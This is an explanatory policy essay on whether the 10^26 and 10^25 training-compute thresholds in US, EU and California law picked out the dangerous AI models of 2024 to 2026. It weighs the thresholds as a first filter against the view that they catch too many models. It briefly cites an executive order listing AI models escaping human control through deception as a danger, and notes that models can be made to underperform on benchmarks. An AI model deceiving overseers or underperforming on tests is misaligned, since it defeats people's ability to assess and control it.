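# Whether 2023 training-compute thresholds captured the dangerous AI models of 2024 to 2026

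## What the 10^26 and 10^25 thresholds counted and what they were for

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much arithmetic goes into making an AI model. Developers whose models exceed it take on duties, such as reporting to a government or testing for particular dangers. The United States set the first threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. European Union negotiators agreed on 10^25 about six weeks later, and California wrote the American figure into state law in 2025.

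All three rules assume that a number a company knows before it finishes building a model can serve as a proxy for how dangerous the model will be. Whether this assumption held between 2024 and 2026 is an empirical question, and the answer depends on easily missed details, such as which operations each law counts and what makes a model dangerous.

### The arithmetic

The thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. FLOP here means a total, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full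 speed. Reaching 10^25 in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs get perhaps half the theoretical speed out of their chips, so they would need about twice as many.

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Until 2024 developers used reinforcement learning mostly to make models helpful and well-behaved, with human ratings as the score. They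 have since used far more of it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A model can also gain capability from compute that its own training total doesn't include. Inference-time compute is what a finished model uses while it answers or acts, and it grows when the model works longer or makes many attempts. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the weaker model gains skill that came from the stronger model's training.

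For pretraining, a single multiplication gets close to the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting steps. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which adds 4.

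Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU line and well under half of the US line.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so P should count only that fraction. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. A company can instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method, or any other, as long as the provider believes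 its estimate is within 30 percent of the truth. That tolerance doesn't affect which side of the EU line Llama 3.1 405B falls on, but a model reported at 9 × 10^24 could actually be above it.

### Three rules built on two numbers

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models" largely by what they could do. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

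Nobody can test a model for any of that before it is built. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for deciding which models developers had to report. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, now the most copied number in AI law, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

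For models above the threshold, the order required companies to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters and how they guarded them, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Companies did not need a licence. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before permanent conditions had replaced the interim ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, instead calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems qualify as covered frontier models.

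The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

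A provider can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and it may argue in the same notification that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, since a model that needs them still carries the risk.

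The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists those duties as evaluating the model (including by attacking it), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

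Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It had not done so by July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

Before California passed its law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the successor as much narrower, with transparency as its main tool. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one must publish a short report with each release. They must also tell the state about critical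 safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Heavier duties apply to a developer that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments with each release, and report to the state on risks from models it uses internally. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and the maximum penalty at $10 million; the final maximum penalty is $1 million.

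SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes an annual review of the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, because late amendments removed the Attorney General's proposed power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have since joined California in enacting frontier-AI laws.

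### Which operations count

Executive Order 14110 referred to the computing power used to train a model but did not specify which stages of training counted. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of training compute at the time usually counted only the final pretraining run, so a company could reasonably have reported only the compute for that run.

The EU count is much wider. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory clauses that precede its articles, includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. As a general rule, the Commission's guidelines count any computing that contributed to those capabilities, including reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data. They exclude safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that score the model's attempts or act as its teacher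 in distillation.

SB 53 is the only one of the three that explicitly includes reinforcement learning in the rule itself. Its compute total covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

The thresholds are harder to apply when one company builds on another's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads the California statute as adding the base model's compute to whatever the second company uses. On that reading, a large firm that adapts another developer's large model for customer service might technically become a frontier developer. It might also be unable to tell, because some developers do not disclose their total compute. Curl gives Alibaba and its Qwen models as an example. The EU guidelines set a clearer rule for most cases, under which a company that modifies a model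 takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

None of the three includes inference-time compute. If a model performs better because its users let it work for hours, its legally counted compute stays the same.

### Why drafters chose compute

When the drafters set the thresholds, it hardly mattered whether they counted fine-tuning compute as well as pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The highest share they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and recalculating the total each time would be burdensome. They also cited estimates that improvements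 made after pretraining, with little extra compute, could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The weakness of counting only pretraining was therefore already known, but it looked tolerable because these gains seemed to add to base capabilities that pretraining still determined.

A major practical advantage of compute was that a company could estimate the total before a large training run began, because it had to reserve chips and money in advance. Capability tests required a model to test, and user counts were not available until release. Regulators who wanted to hear about a model before its release therefore had few other things to measure. An outsider could also check the figure, at least in principle, because the cloud company renting out the chips would know how many ran and for how long.

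Compute also loosely tracked capability. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as training compute rises, a pattern they call scaling laws. Particular skills improve less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Early versions scored close to zero during development, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A compute figure could therefore identify a model as worth examining, but it could not predict what the examiners would find.

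The cost of training also kept the regulated group small. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, put the price of a 10^25 training run at tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. For companies above 10^26, SB 53's author cited hundreds of millions of dollars in a statement reproduced in a California Legislature bill analysis. The bill's opening findings list sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. A compute threshold largely achieved that without defining a small company, though California also added a revenue test.

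Very few models were near either threshold in 2023. OpenAI has never published the training compute for GPT-4, its leading model that year, but outside estimates, including those of the research group Epoch AI, put it at about 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. Similar estimates put Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, at around 5 × 10^25. Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10^23 under the formula, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

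No known model had reached 10^26, and the closest had used about half that much compute. The EU threshold of 10^25 therefore covered some of the largest existing models, while the US threshold of 10^26 would apply only to the next generation. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes about 20 months to go from the EU threshold to the US one.

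### Dangerous models, misses and false alarms

Checking the lines against the record requires a test of danger that does not itself depend on compute. Here a model counts as dangerous if it meets at least one of four indicators:

- its developer applied the safeguards that the developer's own safety rules reserve for high-risk models;
- its developer restricted the release for safety reasons;
- a government restricted it;
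- it was involved in a documented serious incident.

These indicators record what people did about a model or what happened with it, which is easier to establish than what it could have done. But they are imperfect measures of danger. Developers sometimes switch on stronger safeguards because they cannot rule a danger out, so the first indicator includes models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. A government may act on a model for reasons other than safety. A popular model will be involved in more incidents than an obscure one with the same abilities.

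The opposite gap is probably worse. A developer with no safety rules has no high-risk safeguards to apply, so its model can fail to meet the first two indicators however capable it is. The legislative findings in SB 53 state that not all developers report consistently. The law requires published risk assessments only from large companies with models above 10^26, so more evidence is available about those models. A count of dangerous models below the threshold is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

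A miss is a dangerous model below the threshold, and a false alarm is a model above it that meets none of the indicators. Neither count means much by itself, because a threshold of zero would miss nothing and one that no model could reach would never raise a false alarm. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold may cover too much and a high one too little. Reducing both errors at once requires a better measure than compute, or a second measure alongside it.

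The errors also have different consequences. After a false alarm, a company has done unnecessary tests and paperwork, though in the EU it can try to argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. After a miss, the authorities may not learn of the danger. California encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents with models below 10^26 but does not require it, and the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk only if somebody notices the model first. A drafter who worries more about missing a dangerous model than about unnecessary paperwork will set the threshold low, which is one possible explanation for why the EU threshold is a tenth of the US federal one.

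Because of this gap, the same model can count as a success for one threshold and an error for the other. If a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B were dangerous, the EU threshold would capture it and the US threshold would miss it. If the model were harmless, the EU threshold would produce a false alarm and the US threshold would correctly exclude it.

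## The view that the thresholds worked as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds agree with the critics that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is. But they argue that regulators face far more models than they can examine and need an easy test to pick out the ones that deserve a closer look. They consider compute the best such test available before a model exists.

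Heim and Koessler made the fullest version of this case in 2024. In their scheme, a company that crosses the threshold has to notify the government and test its model. The test results, not the compute, then determine which safeguards the company must adopt. The company might have to take a few precautions immediately, such as guarding the model against theft, but it could drop them if the tests went well. They think most rules about AI should not depend on compute at all. Discrimination in hiring, for example, comes from how an employer uses a model, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

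Regulators in other fields already use thresholds as a first filter. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU. The threshold determines which platforms must do the assessment, and crossing it doesn't mean that a platform is dangerous.

### A filter and a measure of danger

A filter only has to select the dangerous models, even if it also selects harmless ones. A measure of danger should rank models correctly. If compute were such a measure, two models trained with the same amount would be about equally dangerous, and every harmless model above the threshold would count against it.

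Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. A low threshold selects 20 models, including all 5 dangerous ones. A high threshold selects 5 models, 4 of them dangerous. The high threshold is the better measure because it sorts 98 of the 100 models correctly, compared with 85 for the low one, but the low threshold is the better filter. Further tests can show that the 15 harmless models it selects are harmless, whereas nobody has to examine the dangerous model that the high threshold misses.

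Many harmless models above 10^25 FLOP would only slightly weaken the view that the thresholds worked as a first filter, provided that testing them is inexpensive, but even a few dangerous models below the threshold could refute it.

### The argument and its premises

The case rests on four premises:

1. Compute tracks capability well enough that dangerous abilities show up first in models with a great deal of it.
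2. A company can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check the figure.
3. A false alarm costs little, because the duty is only to notify and test.
4. No other metric available that early does better.

Heim and Koessler extend the scaling laws from compute to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and the errors compound, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each relationship had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

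Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade. A developer can make a model do badly on a benchmark without reducing its abilities, but shrinking a training run to stay under a threshold produces a weaker model. Better algorithms are the exception, since they deliver the same capability for less compute. Heim and Koessler treat that as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which is fair to developers, but a regulator relying on the threshold would still miss the model.

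Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, makes a narrower, more defensible claim about "anticipated" risks, which are abilities that no current model has but the next generation might. Leading models had been arriving in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 formed one wave, with roughly equal capabilities and similar amounts of training compute. A threshold set between one wave and the next would therefore select the models in which a new danger would first appear. If tests on the new wave found nothing alarming, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next one.

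Some later evidence supports the link between training compute and capability. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference compute (the compute used to produce answers). Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took roughly 25 times as much inference compute.

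Heim and Koessler also made two predictions that can be checked against later events. They thought that improvements made after pretraining were unlikely to let a model leapfrog others with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave reason to doubt both on 4 December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report of his statement, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. His statement doesn't prove that a leapfrog occurred, because the comparison requires rival developers' compute totals, which they keep secret.

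McCandlish's statement also weakens the premise that outsiders can check a model's training compute, because he said they had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Heim and Koessler had in mind checks of a cloud company's records, which show chip use without exposing the model's design or data. But chip-hours alone don't show which jobs count toward the EU total. Generating synthetic data counts and running a failed experiment doesn't, though the two look much the same on the bill. If a developer uses its own data centre, there are no cloud company records to check. In practice, an outsider can check the figure only with access to the developer's records.

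### What a false alarm costs

Heim and Koessler proposed that the cruder a metric is, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Executive Order 14110 fitted this rule well because it required reports but no licence. The EU's AI Act fits it less well because it also requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to reduce systemic risks and secure those models. Heim and Koessler conceded that this might seem like more than a compute figure should trigger, and hoped the EU's codes of practice would tie the heavier measures to test results.

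During the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* put the cost of safety testing at probably under 1 percent of the cost of a GPT-5-level model, which would run to hundreds of millions of dollars. That argument is persuasive at 10^26 but weaker at lower thresholds. One percent of a $200 million model is $2 million. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions about chip rental, the compute for a 10^25 training run cost about $7 million in 2024, so the same tests would add nearly 30 percent to the compute bill. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so that percentage will rise if testing does not get cheaper as quickly. A false alarm at the US threshold is therefore cheap for the company, but at the EU threshold the cost depends on how much testing the Commission expects.

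### The rival metrics

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that advised the state, describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Heim and Koessler graded eleven metrics on that trade-off. The table gives their grades for the six most relevant here.

| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Earliest available |
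|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Before training |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Before release |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Before release |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Before release |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before release |
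| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Before training |

This "first-pass ranking" reflects Heim and Koessler's judgment, not measurements. They rate loss, capability tests, effective compute and risk estimates as better indicators of risk than training compute. They still rank compute first overall because a company can calculate it with little effort before training starts and can't easily fake it. Risk estimates can also be made that early, but they think these take too much effort and are too immature to serve as a filter.

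Effective compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance, so it adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet, although it would seem to solve the problem McCandlish described. Researchers had not agreed on which kind of performance to compare or at what stage of training.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss over time and proposed that developers pace themselves by common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own curve. He considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and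 solve scientific problems. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore miss a stage of training that the EU and California compute totals do include.

The premise that nothing works better than training compute still looks sound for a rule that has to apply before training. It is weaker for a rule that can wait until shortly before release, when capability tests become possible. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute thresholds with capability tests, and adding user numbers to catch the most widely used models.

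### Sparing small developers

Transformer also argues that if regulators dropped compute and judged every model by its dangerous capabilities, someone would have to run expensive tests thousands of times, mostly on models that plainly posed no such risk. The largest companies could afford this, but many startups could not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a similar defence, on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and each does so only once or twice a year. In June 2026 Yo Shavit, who has written on how governments could verify training compute, also defended a threshold as a way to protect small developers from rules meant for large ones.

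The early record in California mostly supports this view. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. But a California Assembly committee had added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups, which suggests that legislators did not trust the compute threshold alone to spare them. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further. It disputes the assumption that a company able to build an expensive model can't be a small one, and prefers revenue as the test. The firm invests in such startups, so it has an interest in the answer.

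Transformer objects to most alternatives on the grounds that regulators can measure them only after release. This is true of user numbers but not of revenue, which a company knows before it trains a model. A revenue threshold, however, would miss a dangerous model from a company with little revenue.

How well a threshold spares smaller developers from regulatory burdens also depends on where it is set. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a proposed 10^25-FLOP threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

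The burden argument concerns the size of companies, not the danger of their models. A threshold could exempt every startup in the country and still miss the dangerous models. It can also exempt large companies, which the argument was not meant to protect. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26, the US threshold has excluded the products of one of the richest developers in the field.

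### What would refute the view

The filter's main weakness is that a regulator may never learn about dangerous models below the threshold. Those that are discovered are not all equally strong evidence against the filter. A small model in 2026 may have a dangerous ability that a much larger one had in 2024. It could still do harm, particularly if anyone can download it, but regulators have had two years to study that ability in the larger model. Transformer expressly set aside the problem of small models catching up, and defended thresholds only as a way to spot dangerous abilities when they first emerge. The Carnegie Endowment cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek's 2025 models as its example of risk below 10^26. These models are strong evidence against the filter only if they had some dangerous ability before any model above the threshold did.

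A model below the threshold that was among the first with a dangerous ability would contradict the premise that such abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. One clear case would show that the threshold was unsafe to rely on. Several cases from more than one developer would be hard to attribute to one company's unusual efficiency.

Even then, the threshold might just be too high. If the dangerous models below 10^26 are all above 10^25, and few harmless models fall in that range, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would fix the filter. Anthropic takes roughly this position. It called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. The filter view fails if dangerous and harmless models use such similar amounts of compute that any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous ones also covers many small developers. The third premise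 would then be false, and the burden argument, which depends on it, would fail too.

Defenders can reply that they never proposed a fixed number. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to review the threshold at least every couple of months, and neither 10^26 nor 10^25 has changed. This is a fair complaint about the laws, but *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments from the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that legislators would probably leave out updating mechanisms unless determined champions pushed for them. Because thresholds work as a filter only if they are updated, and they seldom are, they work less well in practice than on paper.

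The other reply came from Transformer after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. Transformer suggested that lawmakers could also count compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or extend the rule to any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It called that last clause "a bit of a fudge", but the problem is more serious than the phrase implies. Someone would have to test models to find out which ones have similar capabilities, and the filter was meant to avoid that testing.

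McCandlish's statement is close to the kind of evidence that would damage the case for the US threshold, but it covers only "most" of the year's Claude models. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that this leaves room for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, to have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the threshold caught the Claude models that most needed examining. Otherwise it missed them even with reinforcement learning counted, since backslashN noted that McCandlish's figures already include it.

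## The view that the lines were too low and caught harmless models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by outside estimates it was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. EU negotiators chose that figure as their threshold in December, when GPT-4 had been on sale for nine months. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model over the US threshold of 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that set the US threshold.

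The complaint that the lines were too low is therefore mostly about the EU. GPT-4 and its peers caused no catastrophe, and every year more models pass a threshold that only the very largest once reached. On this view, regulators are focusing on models that don't need their attention, and developers are spending money on them unnecessarily.

### Whether the quiet models were harmless

As far as anyone knows, no model of GPT-4's class has killed more than 50 people or done $1 billion in damage, the scale of harm that SB 53 addresses. People do use these models in harmful ways, such as for fraud, but they can use much smaller models for fraud too, and the compute lines were never meant to deal with it.

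The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute. If each had carried an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by now, the chance of seeing none would be 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so the record is compatible with a level of danger that nobody would accept. It is strong evidence against a much higher level, because at 20 percent per model the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about one in 800.

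Defenders of the line also reply that a model may be harmless because somebody tested it and fixed the problems they found. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 before release and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. But little of this was due to the laws, since the EU's and California's duties came later and the executive order left safeguards to the companies.

Llama 3.1 405B is the best available test of this reply because anyone can download it. Users with enough hardware can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and Meta can't take it back. If it has caused no catastrophe in more than two years, its safeguards are probably not the reason. More likely, it couldn't give a would-be attacker enough help to matter, or the people who wanted such help didn't use it. The evidence on the models of 2023 and 2024 therefore favours the critics, though this is a judgement made in hindsight.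 Nobody knew in 2023 how much a model of that size could help someone make a weapon, and testing was meant to find out.

The reply is stronger for newer models whose developers have switched on their high-risk safeguards. If such a model causes no harm, the incident record alone can't show whether the safeguards prevented it or the model was never capable of it.

### How many models the lines would catch

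The other half of the complaint is that a fixed line catches more models as training runs grow. In 2025, two groups of researchers tried to forecast how many it would catch.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total supply of AI computing. Past data suggested that computing used for AI was growing 6.3-fold a year, and another analyst's model of chip supply suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of 4.1-fold. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for running models and for experiments. They also estimated the share of each year's training compute that would go into the largest single model, which had mostly been between 10 and 50 percent in the past.

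Their last step spread the training compute over models of different sizes, grouped into tenfold bands. Between 2017 and 2023, each band had received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as the band below it. If that multiple were exactly ten, every band would contain about the same number of models, because ten times the compute would be shared among models ten times as big. So each time the largest run grows tenfold, the number of new models above a fixed line each year rises by about one band's worth. Models already above the line stay there, so the total grows even faster. By the same method, a line that moved with the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

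Epoch AI first projected spending on the largest computing cluster, the performance that a dollar of hardware buys and the length of the longest training run. It then used the historical pattern to estimate how far other models would fall below the largest one. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, with a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch originally assumed more investment but lowered the figure after adding up the electricity that all the projected runs would need.

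| Source | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI forecast | by 2026 | – | about 10 |
| Epoch AI forecast | start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning forecast | end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI forecast | by 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The brackets show a 90 percent interval for Kumar and Manning, and the results of a conservative and an aggressive scenario for Epoch AI. The two forecasts are fairly close. If the count grew steadily between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030, about 120 models would be above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is more than Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so both probably undercount the models above a line set far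 below the largest models. Epoch AI also counts training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, count as one.

The number of models above 10^26 so far appears to be growing more slowly than the median forecast. The Carnegie Endowment reported only a few in October 2025, less than three months before the date for which Epoch AI forecast 10. The evidence for late 2026 is indirect. McCandlish put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below the line, and Vladimir Nesov, in the discussion under backslashN's post, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are all below it. If one of the richest developers contributes only a handful of models, the others have to supply nearly all of the 30 forecast for January.

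The largest runs may also have grown more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and growth of 4.6-fold a year would bring the largest run to nearly 5 × 10^27 after three years. David Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 in November 2026, as EconoTimes reported. His figure is a round number, and companies keep the actual totals secret. If it is close, growth has been nearer 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI's conservative scenario, with 10 models above 10^26 by January, looks more plausible than its median.

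None of this helps the EU much, because a Claude model that stays under 10^26 can still be several times over the EU's threshold of 10^25. The number of models over the EU threshold was 30 in April 2025 and can only have risen since. The complaint that the thresholds catch too many models is strong against 10^25 but, so far, weak against 10^26.

### From models to regulated companies

A count of models above the line overstates how many the EU regulates. Kumar and Manning point out that the AI Act doesn't reach models offered only outside the EU, such as in China, and that it may not cover image and video generators. They also worried that the count could be too low, since companies that modify somebody else's model might take on duties of their own. The Commission's one-third rule for modified models, published a few months later, mostly removed that worry.

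The count of models overstates the number of companies even more, because one developer may release several large models in a year. Kumar and Manning's reasoning shows how few developers there can be. If the largest model takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, while as many as twenty could if it takes 5 percent. They expect the field to widen, so this reply to the crowding complaint is sound today but will probably get weaker. The reply also leaves part of the burden in place, because the EU requires an evaluation of each model and California requires a report with each release. A company with six models above the line has to run six sets of tests, though such a company can afford them.

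In the EU, the provider of a harmless model can also contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. In 2023 that argument would have had almost no chance for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because such a model was among the strongest in the world. It should be much easier to make when the leading models have used fifty times as much compute. Contesting the presumption therefore gets easier as the threshold becomes outdated, which is an advantage of the EU's approach. But each provider has to make its case separately and meet its duties in the meantime, and the Commission has to judge each case. That is manageable for 30 models, but for 165 it would be simpler to raise the threshold.

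### Sacks and the draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The next day Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, attacked the draft in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He accepted that parts of the bill might suit the companies building the most advanced models, but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm startups, according to the text in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

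On compute alone, Sacks is right to say "eventually". If computation keeps getting cheaper at the pace Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run will fall from about $7 million in 2024 to less than $1 million by 2030, which many startups could afford.

But the proposal behind the bill doesn't rely on compute alone. Anthropic (2026) set it out in June as its *Advanced AI Framework*, choosing 10^25 on its understanding of what a potentially dangerous model takes to train. A developer has to meet two conditions before any duty applies:

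- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A startup with $20 million in sales could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the number of companies that meet both the compute and revenue conditions as small.

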